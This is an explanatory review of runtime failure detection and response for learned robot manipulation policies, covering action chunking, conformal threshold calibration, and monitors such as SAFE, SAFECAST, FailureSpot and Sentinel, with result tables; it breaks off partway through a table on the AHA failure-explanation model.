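# From detecting to acting on robot risk at runtime: diagnosis, calibration, shielding and predictive verification

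## What lies between a warning and a robot's response

Runtime safety in robotics covers how a robot's software detects that a task is going wrong while the robot is working, and what the robot does next. Much of the recent work deals with robots that run on a learned policy, a program (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot observes into its next actions. Engineers train this program on examples rather than writing it line by line, so nobody can tell from the code how the robot will behave in a scene the examples did not cover. A second program can run alongside the policy and raise an alarm when failure looks likely, but the alarm alone does not change what the robot does. Something still has to determine what kind of problem it is, whether the alarm warrants a response, and which response would help.

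### How a learned policy runs a robot

A common way to train these policies is behavioural cloning. People demonstrate a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and training adjusts the network to reproduce those movements from the images. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes a written instruction as well as images, so one network can perform many tasks.

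The policy takes in the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and returns a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot executes part or all of the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. Virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies use chunks in some form, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* The number of actions in a chunk is the prediction horizon, and the number the robot executes before the policy takes in new images is the execution horizon. In one simulation experiment in *When to Switch* (2026), policies that predicted 40 actions and executed only the first 20 did better than policies that executed every action they predicted, probably because the last actions in a chunk are the least accurate.

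Between observations the robot moves open-loop, meaning no new image affects its motion. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested action chunks of different lengths on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects. Chunks of about one second worked best on both (25 actions at 25 per second on one, 30 at 30 per second on the other). With longer chunks, the robot kept executing a plan for an object that had since moved. Computing a chunk also takes time. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black (2025) handles delays of more than 300 milliseconds, over 30% of the prediction horizon, by computing the next chunk while the current one runs. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) notes that unless the actions are aligned to account for the delay, the robot executes them in a physical state that has already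 changed. A warning therefore tends to arrive during a movement that the software has already scheduled.

Small errors in this loop compound. A gripper that ends one chunk two millimetres off starts the next from a position slightly unlike those in the demonstrations. The network's output is a little less reliable there, so the next chunk ends further off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this problem back to the beginnings of imitation learning in 1988. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for simple policies with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign, whereas with discrete actions it grows at most polynomially.

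In a made-up example, a robot starts with an error of 1 mm. If each step adds another millimetre, the error is 26 mm after 25 steps and 51 mm after 50. If each step instead increases the error by 10%, it is only 11 mm after 25 steps but 117 mm after 50. The exponential error stays smaller than the linear one for the first 38 steps.

Richer policies, chunking, and training data that covers a wide range of situations all reduce the problem. Replanning more often from new observations is less reliable than one might expect. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors at many points of twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. Errors commonly grew in the states where he could resolve the rate, and he could confidently classify few states as stable. Computing a new chunk after the disturbance rarely made growing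 errors shrink. Li and colleagues describe a policy that barely moves during the first steps of each chunk. When the robot replanned early, the camera image had hardly changed, so the network predicted the same slow start again and the arm never moved past it.

In long tasks, the chance of failure also accumulates across subtasks. If a task has ten subtasks and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. In practice, the subtasks are not independent. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, note that an early mistake about which object the instruction means can stay hidden until a much later contact reveals it.

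### Five questions about one cup

Take an invented case. A robot arm has the instruction to put a cup on a shelf, and a glass vase stands next to the cup. The policy produces 25 actions per second and the arm executes one second's worth at a time. Just after the last camera image somebody bumps the table, and the cup slides three centimetres. The gripper is now heading for the spot where the cup used to be. One attempt at a task from start to end, with everything observed and done, is a rollout, and this one is about to fail. Five questions stand between the first sign of that and a useful response:

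1. Is something wrong? (monitoring)
2. What kind of thing is it? (diagnosis)
3. Is the signal strong enough to act on? (calibration)
4. Which commands must not reach the motors? (shielding)
5. Which continuation is likely to go well? (steering)

A runtime monitor is a program that computes a failure score at each step of a rollout as it happens, with higher scores when failure seems more likely. As the gripper nears the empty spot, the score climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.7. The alarm time is the first step at which the score reaches a threshold. Kim and colleagues write this as t_alarm = min{t : s_t ≥ η_t}, where s_t is the score at step t and η_t is the threshold, which may vary over the rollout. An alarm is early or late relative to the failure onset, the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. In this example, the onset is when the fingers close on air.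 An alarm half a second before the onset leaves about twelve actions in which to respond.

Diagnosis identifies the failure mode, or kind of failure, which a warning score of 0.7 does not show. The failure might be a missed grasp, a wrong placement or a lack of progress, and the remedy depends on which it is. After a missed grasp, the arm should back off and take a new image. If the network had instead picked the wrong shelf, a new image would probably lead to the same wrong shelf. Diagnosis methods range from fixed lists of failure classes to vision-language models that describe the failure in words.

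The monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At 0.3 it would interrupt many rollouts that were going fine, and at 0.9 it would not raise an alarm until the gripper had closed. Calibration means setting the threshold from recorded rollouts so that a stated error rate holds. With recordings of 200 successful attempts, an engineer could pick the value that only ten of them reach, which puts the false-alarm rate (the share of rollouts that would have succeeded on which the monitor raises an alarm) at about 5%. The early detection rate is the share of failing rollouts on which the alarm comes no later than the failure onset. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates, so the engineer has to balance earlier detection against more false alarms. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing such thresholds, turns the recorded rate into a guarantee about future rollouts, provided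 that the recorded and future rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their statistics. Dimmer lighting or a retrained policy can be enough to break that assumption.

A well-placed threshold does not help much if it is applied to the wrong signal. Li and colleagues tested a method that cuts an action chunk short and replans when the policy's candidate actions disagree with each other. The method triggers replanning rather than detecting failures, but the lesson also applies to failure monitors. It never beat the best fixed execution horizon. Disagreement was high when the scene was unfamiliar or several actions were equally good, but a new image did not change the decision in either case. Disagreement was low when the policy was confident, even if the object was about to move away. In the cup example, the network may well be confident, since its last image showed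 a cup where the gripper is going.

An intervention is any change to the robot's behaviour made because of a risk signal, such as a stop, a retry, a reset or a handover to a person. Kim and colleagues write that a calibrated alarm may justify stopping or backtracking, but does not show whether the robot needs a new plan for the whole task or a small local adjustment. They add that nobody has yet worked out a systematic mapping from kinds of signal to kinds of response.

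A shield, or safety filter, can protect the vase. It sits between the policy and the motors and replaces commands it classifies as unsafe. If the next command would swing the wrist into the vase, the shield substitutes a similar command that avoids it, for instance by using a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. The shield can do this whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm. It does not correct the grasp, so the gripper still misses the cup.

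Steering tries to reach the cup by changing or choosing among a policy's actions during a rollout, without retraining the policy. The software might draw five candidate chunks from the network, use a world model (a learned model that predicts what will follow from a proposed action) to forecast the outcome of each, and send the most promising one to the arm. This takes time, and the cup may move again before it finishes. Choosing among candidates also can't produce a movement that the policy never proposes. Li and colleagues ran into the same limit with a different steering method, which adjusts the random noise that a frozen policy turns into actions. On the hardest condition of a conveyor-belt task, success rose from none of 5 trials to 9 of 15. Averaged over all nine conditions, the gain was between 4 and 20 percentage points, but success fell in some conditions, and simply changing the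 execution horizon achieved about as much.

If all five candidates miss, the robot needs a fallback, a prepared safe behaviour it can switch to. The arm could lift its gripper straight up. Freezing in place is the obvious choice for a stationary arm, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robot deployments, lists robots for which an immediate stop can be dangerous, including those that are balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile.

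### Where the order comes from

The sequence follows Kim and colleagues, who describe risk assessment during a rollout as a progression from recognising risk to acting on it, with subsections on monitoring, diagnosis, shielding and steering. They treat calibration mostly within monitoring, as the step that turns a raw score into an alarm. It deserves separate treatment because a score can rank failed rollouts mostly above successful ones and still come with a threshold that triggers far too often.

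The order is a way of sorting methods, and real systems skip and merge stages. Kim and colleagues call their diagram of the field a map rather than a rigid architecture. A shield may check every command without any diagnosis, and a steering method may compare predicted outcomes at every chunk without waiting for an alarm. Some methods push actions away from obstacles while generating them, so avoiding the hazard and choosing the continuation become one operation. There can also be good reason to block a movement first and diagnose the fault afterwards, as when the robot is close to the vase. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a high-risk movement should not continue unchanged merely because the fault's classification is still uncertain.

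Engineers have long divided a similar problem into fault detection, isolation and recovery, which NASA treats as a basic software requirement for space systems. This older practice mostly deals with parts that break, such as a drifting sensor or a weak motor, and engineers can often compare the machine's behaviour with a physical model of how it should behave. In the cup example, every part works as designed, but the need for a defined response still applies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for each monitored condition to have a threshold, a required response and a deadline. For the cup, the robot could be required to lift the gripper ten centimetres at a score of 0.6, starting within 0.2 seconds.

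### What can back a claim of safety

Papers on all these stages report that their method makes robots safer, but "safer" means different things in different papers. Kim and colleagues sort the support for these claims into three kinds.

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system stays within stated limits, given an explicit model of the robot and its surroundings. It can show that the wrist will never touch the vase, as long as the vase is where the model has it and the arm moves as the model assumes. Proofs about the learned policy itself are hard to obtain. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain that classical verification explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a program, and that deep neural networks are difficult to analyze this way. A weaker alternative, falsification, searches for an input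 that makes the system break its specification, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification. Shields are appealing partly because engineers can prove something about a comparatively simple layer around the network without having to prove anything about the network itself.

Statistical evidence bounds a probability under stated assumptions. Calibrating a threshold can show that false alarms will stay below 5% over many rollouts like the recorded ones, but it gives no assurance about this particular cup or about a kitchen unlike those in the recordings.

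An empirical result can show that a method worked in particular tests, on those tasks and with that robot, but it does not guarantee how the method will handle rare cases. Robot experiments are slow, so the samples are often small. Li and colleagues ran 15 to 20 trials per setting on real robots and caution against reading much into small differences. By the usual exact calculation, 14 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 68% and nearly 100%.

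*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds operational evidence, the record of a system in actual use. This evidence has the realism that laboratory tests lack, but a clean record may only reflect light use, cautious operators or incomplete reporting.

Success needs to be measured as carefully as the evidence is chosen. If the arm gets the cup onto the shelf but cracks the vase on the way, a benchmark that checks only the cup's final position counts a success. The same benchmark counts a failure when the robot recognises the trouble, backs off and leaves everything intact. Both Kim and colleagues and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore separate four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. An intervention that turns unsafe failures into safe ones can be well worth having even if the task success rate stays the same.

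## An alarm read from a policy's internal state (SAFE)

A runtime monitor could compute its score from the camera images, but running a second large model on them at every step is slow. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the numbers that the policy has already computed while choosing its next action, which adds almost no computation. In the cup example, the layers of the policy network turn the last image and the instruction into long lists of numbers before the network outputs a movement. If those numbers look different when a task is going badly, a very small second network can learn the difference.

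### What the detector reads and how it learns

Gu and colleagues applied SAFE to three VLA policies. OpenVLA, which is open source, outputs one action at a time as a string of discrete symbols (tokens), much as a language model outputs words. Physical Intelligence's π0 starts with random noise and gradually shapes it into an action chunk. π0-FAST, a variant, outputs the chunk as compressed tokens. In all three, SAFE reads the final layer's hidden state, the vector the policy computes just before it decodes an action. Each step yields many such vectors (for instance, one per token), so the team tried several ways to reduce them to one, such as averaging them or keeping only the last. They chose the method that worked best on held-out rollouts from the training tasks.

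The detector comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP passes the vector e_t from each step through a two-layer network g, maps the output to a number between 0 and 1 with a function σ, and adds up these numbers over all steps so far: s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)). After 50 steps, the score can be between 0 and 50. SAFE-LSTM uses a one-layer recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and outputs a new score between 0 and 1 at each step. Either version typically trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

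Each training rollout is labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. The SAFE-MLP loss is the sum of (t − s_t) over all steps for a failed rollout and the sum of s_t for a successful one, so training pushes scores up throughout failures and down throughout successes. Every score includes the output at step 1, so in a failed rollout of 100 steps that output counts 100 times in the loss, while the output at step 100 counts once. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the start of a failed rollout, when the robot has usually done nothing wrong yet.

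### Results on seen and unseen tasks

Most earlier detectors each handled only one task, so they are of little use for a policy that accepts any written instruction. Gu and colleagues therefore held some tasks out of the detector's training. On LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, they recorded 50 rollouts per task and held out three tasks. On SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot set-ups, they used four tasks per robot and held out one. They also ran π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, where they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks.

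The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot finishes the task, so every failure lasts until the time limit and every success is shorter. A detector that only counted steps would therefore look perfect. To prevent this, SAFE cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one for the LIBERO comparison.

SAFE measures ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means every failed rollout scores higher than every successful one.

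| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

The results in the last column come from a different method in each row, and SAFE-MLP is more consistent than any of them. Averaged over the four simulated settings, SAFE-MLP scores 78.0 on unseen tasks. The best single alternative, which compares each hidden state with stored ones from successful and failed rollouts, scores 73.9. Most of that gap comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP's average lead is about one point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs with different task splits.

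On the real robot, SAFE-MLP separates failures from successes well on tasks it was trained on, but its score drops by more than 22 points on new ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that generalising was harder than in simulation because the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly fails by moving erratically until the arm leaves the camera's view, which a detector can recognise in any task.

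SAFE-MLP also often raised its alarm before the moment at which people watching videos of the failed rollouts said they would have taken over. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. These first-step alarms presumably rest on something in the starting scene or the instruction that tends to go with failure, since the robot has hardly moved and there is no mistake yet to react to. They might justify not starting the task, but they don't show when to step in during it.

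### From a score to an alarm threshold

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction. The idea is easiest to follow with a threshold that stays constant over the rollout.

Suppose an engineer has 19 successful rollouts for calibration and wants false alarms on at most 10% of future successful rollouts. She records each rollout's highest score, because a single step above the threshold triggers the alarm. She then sorts the 19 maxima and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with these 19, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability. In general, with n calibration rollouts and a target rate α, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This result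 does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

The 10% is an average over all sets of 19 rollouts that she might have recorded, and she has only one set. Her threshold is the second-highest of the 19 maxima. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 20% if at most one of her maxima falls in the top fifth of the maxima that successful rollouts produce in the long run. For continuous scores, this has a probability of 0.8^19 + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8^18, or about 8%. So roughly one engineer in twelve who follows the procedure correctly gets a monitor that interrupts more than a fifth of successful rollouts. With 199 calibration rollouts, the chance is below one in a thousand.

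A constant threshold works poorly for SAFE-MLP because its score is a running total, which gradually rises even during successful rollouts. A threshold high enough for the end of a long success would be far too high at the start. SAFE therefore uses functional conformal prediction to calibrate a threshold curve that varies by step. Roughly, the method uses some successful rollouts to compute an average score μ_t for each step and a width that reflects how much scores normally vary at that step. For each remaining calibration rollout, it finds the largest number of widths by which the score ever exceeds the average. The ranking argument then applies to these numbers as it did to the maxima.

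Suppose the scores of successful rollouts average 2 at step 20, with a width of 0.5, and 8 at step 100, with a width of 2. A calibration rollout that scores 3 at step 20 and 11 at step 100 is 2 widths above average at step 20 and 1.5 at step 100. If it is never more than 2 widths above average, it contributes the number 2. If the 18th smallest of 19 such numbers is 2.4, the threshold is 2 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 at step 20 and 8 + 2.4 × 2 = 12.8 at step 100. The score of a new successful rollout stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability of at least 90%, again on average over calibration sets.

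The guarantee covers only successful rollouts. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in one rollout out of ten would satisfy it and miss 90% of the failures. Limiting missed failures requires a second calibration on failed rollouts, which a later section describes. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm declares a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. Their π0 policy succeeds in 85.2% of LIBERO-10 rollouts. With α at 15%, false alarms could occur in almost 13% of all rollouts, while only about 15% fail. Even if the monitor caught every failure, nearly half of its alarms could be false.

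Exchangeability is the weakest assumption in practice. The guarantee also averages over tasks, so a false-alarm rate of 10% over ten equally common tasks could mean 1% on nine of them and 91% on the tenth. An unseen task may well behave like the tenth. Gu and colleagues calibrated on seen tasks and measured false alarms on unseen ones. The rate was close to the target on two of their five benchmarks and above it on the other three. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold on unseen tasks and keep the procedure as a principled way of choosing a threshold. That is reasonable, but on a new task α still sets the threshold without bounding the false-alarm rate.

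### Calibrating for changed scenes and instructions

One remedy is to collect rollouts that resemble what the robot will meet later. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) start from a SAFE-type detector and add contrast sets, which are rollouts under small deliberate changes. In simulation, they added objects chosen not to affect the task or get in the robot's way, and had a language model reword each instruction three ways. On a real Franka arm, they also varied the background and added clutter. They reran the unchanged policy under each new condition, so the additional rollouts show what it does there. They then added these rollouts to the detector's training data, the calibration data or both.

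The tests used stronger changes than the contrast sets, including new objects, new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table shows F1 averaged over targets from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Policy and setting | Alarm on every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
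| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but with π0 on the real robot, both score far below the rule in the first column, which always raises an alarm. F1 gives no credit for leaving successful rollouts alone, so this rule does well whenever failures are common. Its score implies that about 58% of the real-robot π0 test rollouts failed. With that many failures, plain SAFE's F1 of only 0.17 at a 10% target means that it missed most of them.

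Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC, which rises in all four settings. It goes from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real robot and from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation, although the second gain isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. They calculate the ROC-AUC only over the part of the curve that their α values trace, so, unlike in the first table, 0.5 doesn't correspond to guessing.

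The gain depends on which changes go into the contrast sets. In simulation, combining new objects with rewordings gave the best F1 for both policies, but for π0 it gave the worst ROC-AUC (0.28, against 0.47 with new objects alone). Pooling a wider range of changes generally did worse than using only those two. Small samples may be part of the problem. To calibrate π0-FAST on the real robot, the team had 19 successful rollouts from ordinary scenes, as many as in the example above, and 12 from altered ones.

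A detector trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real contrast-set rollouts did better on the real robot than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data (F1 of 0.52 against 0.48), which could save a lot of robot time. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that none of this restores exchangeability. Contrast sets bring the calibration data closer to the conditions of later use, but a change they do not cover can still make the threshold unreliable.

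### Locating the failure in time

Contrast sets leave SAFE's labels unchanged, so every step of a failed rollout still counts as failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single label per rollout but doesn't apply it to every step. Its first training rule compares only the highest score in each rollout, which should be greater in a failed rollout than in a successful one by a set margin. The detector can therefore put the peak wherever the evidence is strongest. The second rule uses the step where the score rises most sharply as a proxy for the failure onset, and requires the average score after that step to exceed the average before it.

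Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, with conformal thresholds at targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek reaches 83.4% with OpenVLA, against 77.5% for SAFE-MLP, and 89.2% against 80.1% with π0. On a real xArm robot running π0.5, a successor to π0, it scores 91.4% against 79.7% on unseen tasks with cubes. SAFE-MLP is slightly ahead on the cube tasks used for training (99.2% against 96.6%), so Hide-and-Seek mainly helps on new tasks. To test the labels' effect, Park and colleagues also trained a detector that gave every step the rollout's label, with the other settings unchanged. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points with both policies.

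Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, collect some step-by-step labels instead. They first train a detector on rough labels computed from the policy's actions, treating a step as suspicious if successive action chunks disagree or the movements are unusually large. Then they pick the rollouts on which this detector is least certain, up to 15% of those available from the training tasks, and mark by hand where each one goes wrong. They evaluate single steps as well as whole rollouts, so a high score long before the robot has done anything wrong does not improve a detector's results.

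On seven unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0, the better version of FailureSpot has a step-level ROC-AUC of 90.5, compared with 76.6 for the better version of SAFE. With π0-FAST, the figures are 85.8 and 81.9. With OpenVLA, SAFE is slightly ahead, at 67.7 to 66.5. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks to compare.

Their experiment also shows how much SAFE depends on the variety of its training tasks. They trained it on three tasks and tested it on seven, whereas Gu and colleagues trained it on seven and tested it on three. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC for whole OpenVLA rollouts on unseen tasks was 54.5, compared with 73.5 in the original paper and 50 for guessing. Other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to the drop.

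### Failures that look normal from the inside

A more basic objection applies to all of these detectors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and groups them by where the judgment comes from: people, written rules, separately trained models, or the policy's own computations. It finds that the fewer resources a judgment takes and the earlier it comes, the less it reveals about the task. It places SAFE in the last group, whose signals "describe the model itself" and so are only indirectly linked to actual performance. These detectors could therefore miss a failure if the policy's internal state looks the same as it does during normal work, as it might when a robot misses its grasp and continues to the shelf with an empty gripper.

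The objection is convincing for signals that only measure the policy's confidence. Gu and colleagues tried four scores based on the probabilities that a policy assigns to its own action tokens, and on unseen tasks these averaged between 54 and 62, not far above guessing. Unlike these scores, SAFE uses labels that record whether the task actually succeeded. In two of the paper's example rollouts on unseen tasks, the robot misses its grasp and goes on to the placing movement anyway, and SAFE flags both. These rollouts match the case that the objection describes, though two hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

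FailureSpot provides a better test. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 often fails by repeating the same useless grasp, with close agreement between successive action chunks. A detector trained only on rough labels derived from the policy's actions did worse than guessing, with a step-level ROC-AUC of 31 on unseen tasks, because those labels classified the repeated grasps as normal. The same kind of network, reading the same internal state but trained on the hand-marked rollouts, reached 90.5. The internal state already contained the information needed to detect these failures, but the detector needed labels from outside the policy to learn to use it.

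Judging from the outside is not necessarily better either. Park and colleagues compared their detector with a vision-language model that watched the camera images. The vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 71%, against 84% for their detector, and took more than two seconds per step. However, it was fairly small, and the whole rollout was counted as a failure if the model judged any single frame a failure, so a more careful set-up might do better.

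The objection therefore applies to SAFE mainly when a failure is unlike those in its training data, which is consistent with the 64.2 on new real-world tasks. In some failed rollouts, the people marking the videos saw nothing wrong until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such cases are hard for any detector. The score also cannot respond to a sudden change, such as the bumped table, until the policy takes in a new image.

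## Telling erratic motion from stalled progress (Sentinel)

SAFE reduces a rollout to one score, so its alarm looks the same whatever has gone wrong. Suppose the arm in the cup example wavers between gripping the cup from the left and from the right, and jerks back and forth next to the vase. It should stop at once, before it hits something. If it instead picks up the cup cleanly and carries it smoothly to the wrong shelf, a few seconds' delay matters less, but the robot needs a different plan. The two cases also need different detectors, because the jerking shows up in the policy's own outputs, while recognising the wrong shelf requires knowing the task.

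*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a runtime monitor with one detector for erratic motion and another for steady motion that doesn't advance the task. The work first appeared in 2024, and Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), gives the full method and its limits. Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, which produce action chunks from random noise, as π0 does.

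### Comparing overlapping predictions

In most of the experiments, the policy predicts 16 actions, the robot executes four, and the policy predicts another 16. Twelve of the new actions are for moments that the previous prediction already covered. If the task is going normally, the two sets of actions for those moments should be similar.

Comparing one chunk with the next isn't enough, however. A policy that has learned to pass the vase on either side may produce a chunk that goes left and then one that goes right, even though both routes are fine. Sentinel's detector for erratic motion, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), therefore draws 32 or 256 chunks each time, depending on the task, and compares the two sets. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

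D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are the overlapping parts of two chunks from the earlier set, b and b′ are those of two chunks from the later set, and E is the average over pairs. The function k measures two movements' similarity, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

For example, suppose k is 1 for two chunks that pass the vase on the same side and 0 for two that pass on opposite sides. If half the chunks go left and half go right in both sets, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, even though many individual pairs disagree. If all the chunks in the second set go left, the policy has committed to a side, and D = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. If all the chunks in the next set then go right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout, so a policy that commits once totals 0.5, while one that then switches sides five times totals 10.5.

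Agia uses conformal prediction on successful rollouts alone to set the alarm threshold, with a target of 5% false alarms. The simulated tasks had 50 calibration rollouts each, but the real-world task had ten, which is too few to guarantee that target. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. STAC's score is a running total, like SAFE-MLP's, so longer rollouts are more likely to cross the threshold.

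STAC's detection rate also depends on how long the robot moves between predictions. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions at a time, 78% with four and 61% with two. Agia attributes the drop to the scene changing little in two steps, so successive predictions stay similar even when the policy is failing.

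### Judging progress from video

Sentinel's other detector is a general-purpose vision-language model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. It receives the images so far (about one per second), a detailed description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The elapsed time and limit help it distinguish a slow robot halfway through its task from a stuck one. As prompted, the model writes questions about the video, answers them, assesses the progress and finishes with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel queried it twice per rollout.

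GPT-4o needed video to recognize success in Close Box, a simulated task in which two mobile arms fold down the three lids of a box. Given only the latest image, it classified every rollout as a failure because it could not tell that the lids were closed. With video, it raised false alarms on 9% of the successful rollouts. But in Cover Object, where the two arms pull a cloth over a box, it raised false alarms on 95% of the successes even with video. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false alarm rate was 16% on Cover Object and 65% on Close Box. Sentinel uses the better model for each task, so its results are probably somewhat better than those of a model chosen in advance.

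### What each detector caught

Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. This rule needs no recorded failures for tuning, but in the worst case its false-alarm rate is the sum of the two detectors' rates. To cause failures, the experiments changed the sizes or positions of objects beyond what the demonstrations covered. Each table cell gives the share of failures caught, then the false-alarm rate. Push Chair is a real-world task in which a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table.

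| Task and main kind of failure | STAC alone | Vision-language model alone | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Close Box, stalled progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cover Object, stalled progress | 12% / 7% | 79% / 16% | 82% / 20% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

In Cover Object, the robot typically fails by letting go of the cloth before reaching the box. STAC misses nearly all of these failures because the robot makes one smooth movement. A majority vote over three prompts improved the vision-language model, and Sentinel then caught 88% of failures with 11% false alarms. Overall, Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detects 18% more failures than either detector alone.

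Combining the two detectors is worthwhile when nobody knows which kind of failure to expect. On the erratic Close Box failures, STAC alone classified 96% of rollouts correctly and Sentinel only 91%, because the second detector added false alarms and STAC had missed almost no failures. The real-robot results come from only ten successes and ten failures, so one rollout changes the rate for its group by ten percentage points.

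The table also shows that the two detectors do not cleanly separate the two kinds of failure. STAC caught 65% of the stalled Close Box rollouts, and the vision-language model caught 77% of the erratic ones. Knowing which detector raised the alarm therefore suggests the kind of failure but does not establish it. Sentinel does not use this information, since it stops the robot in either case.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this acceptable because stalled progress develops slowly and does not need urgent intervention. But the tasks were short. On Close Box, which has a 24-second limit, the model's alarms came at about 21 seconds. These times are based on steps in recorded rollouts and apparently exclude the response time. Adding 14 seconds would put the alarm after the end of the task. Some smooth failures also cause harm. If an arm steadily sweeps the vase off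 the table, its motion is consistent, so STAC may not react, and the GPT-4o detector would respond long after the vase had broken.

The thesis itself states some of these limits. The two categories may not cover all failures, and adding others might cover more of them and help in choosing a remedy. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Like SAFE, it does not guarantee what share of failures it will catch.

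### Naming the cause in words

A robot that is to do more than stop needs a more specific description of the problem than "erratic" or "stalled". Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model to provide one. They started from successful demonstrations of 79 simulated tasks and spoiled them on purpose in seven ways:

- the gripper doesn't close on the object
- the object slips out of the gripper
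- the gripper moves to a position slightly off target
- it turns to the wrong angle
- it doesn't turn at all
- the robot does the steps in the wrong order
- it handles the wrong object

Because the software introduced each fault itself, it could also write the correct explanation from a template. This produced about 49,000 pairs of images and questions without anyone labeling failures by hand. Each image is a grid with one row per camera and one column per key moment up to the current subtask. The model first answers whether the subtask succeeded and, if not, explains why. Duan and colleagues mixed in ordinary questions about photographs to preserve the model's general knowledge.

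They compared it with GPT-4o, which was given five worked examples in its prompt. The explanation score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely an explanation matches the reference.

| Test set | Correct verdict, AHA | Correct verdict, GPT-4o | Explanation score, AHA | Explanation score, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new simulated tasks | 70% | 61% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
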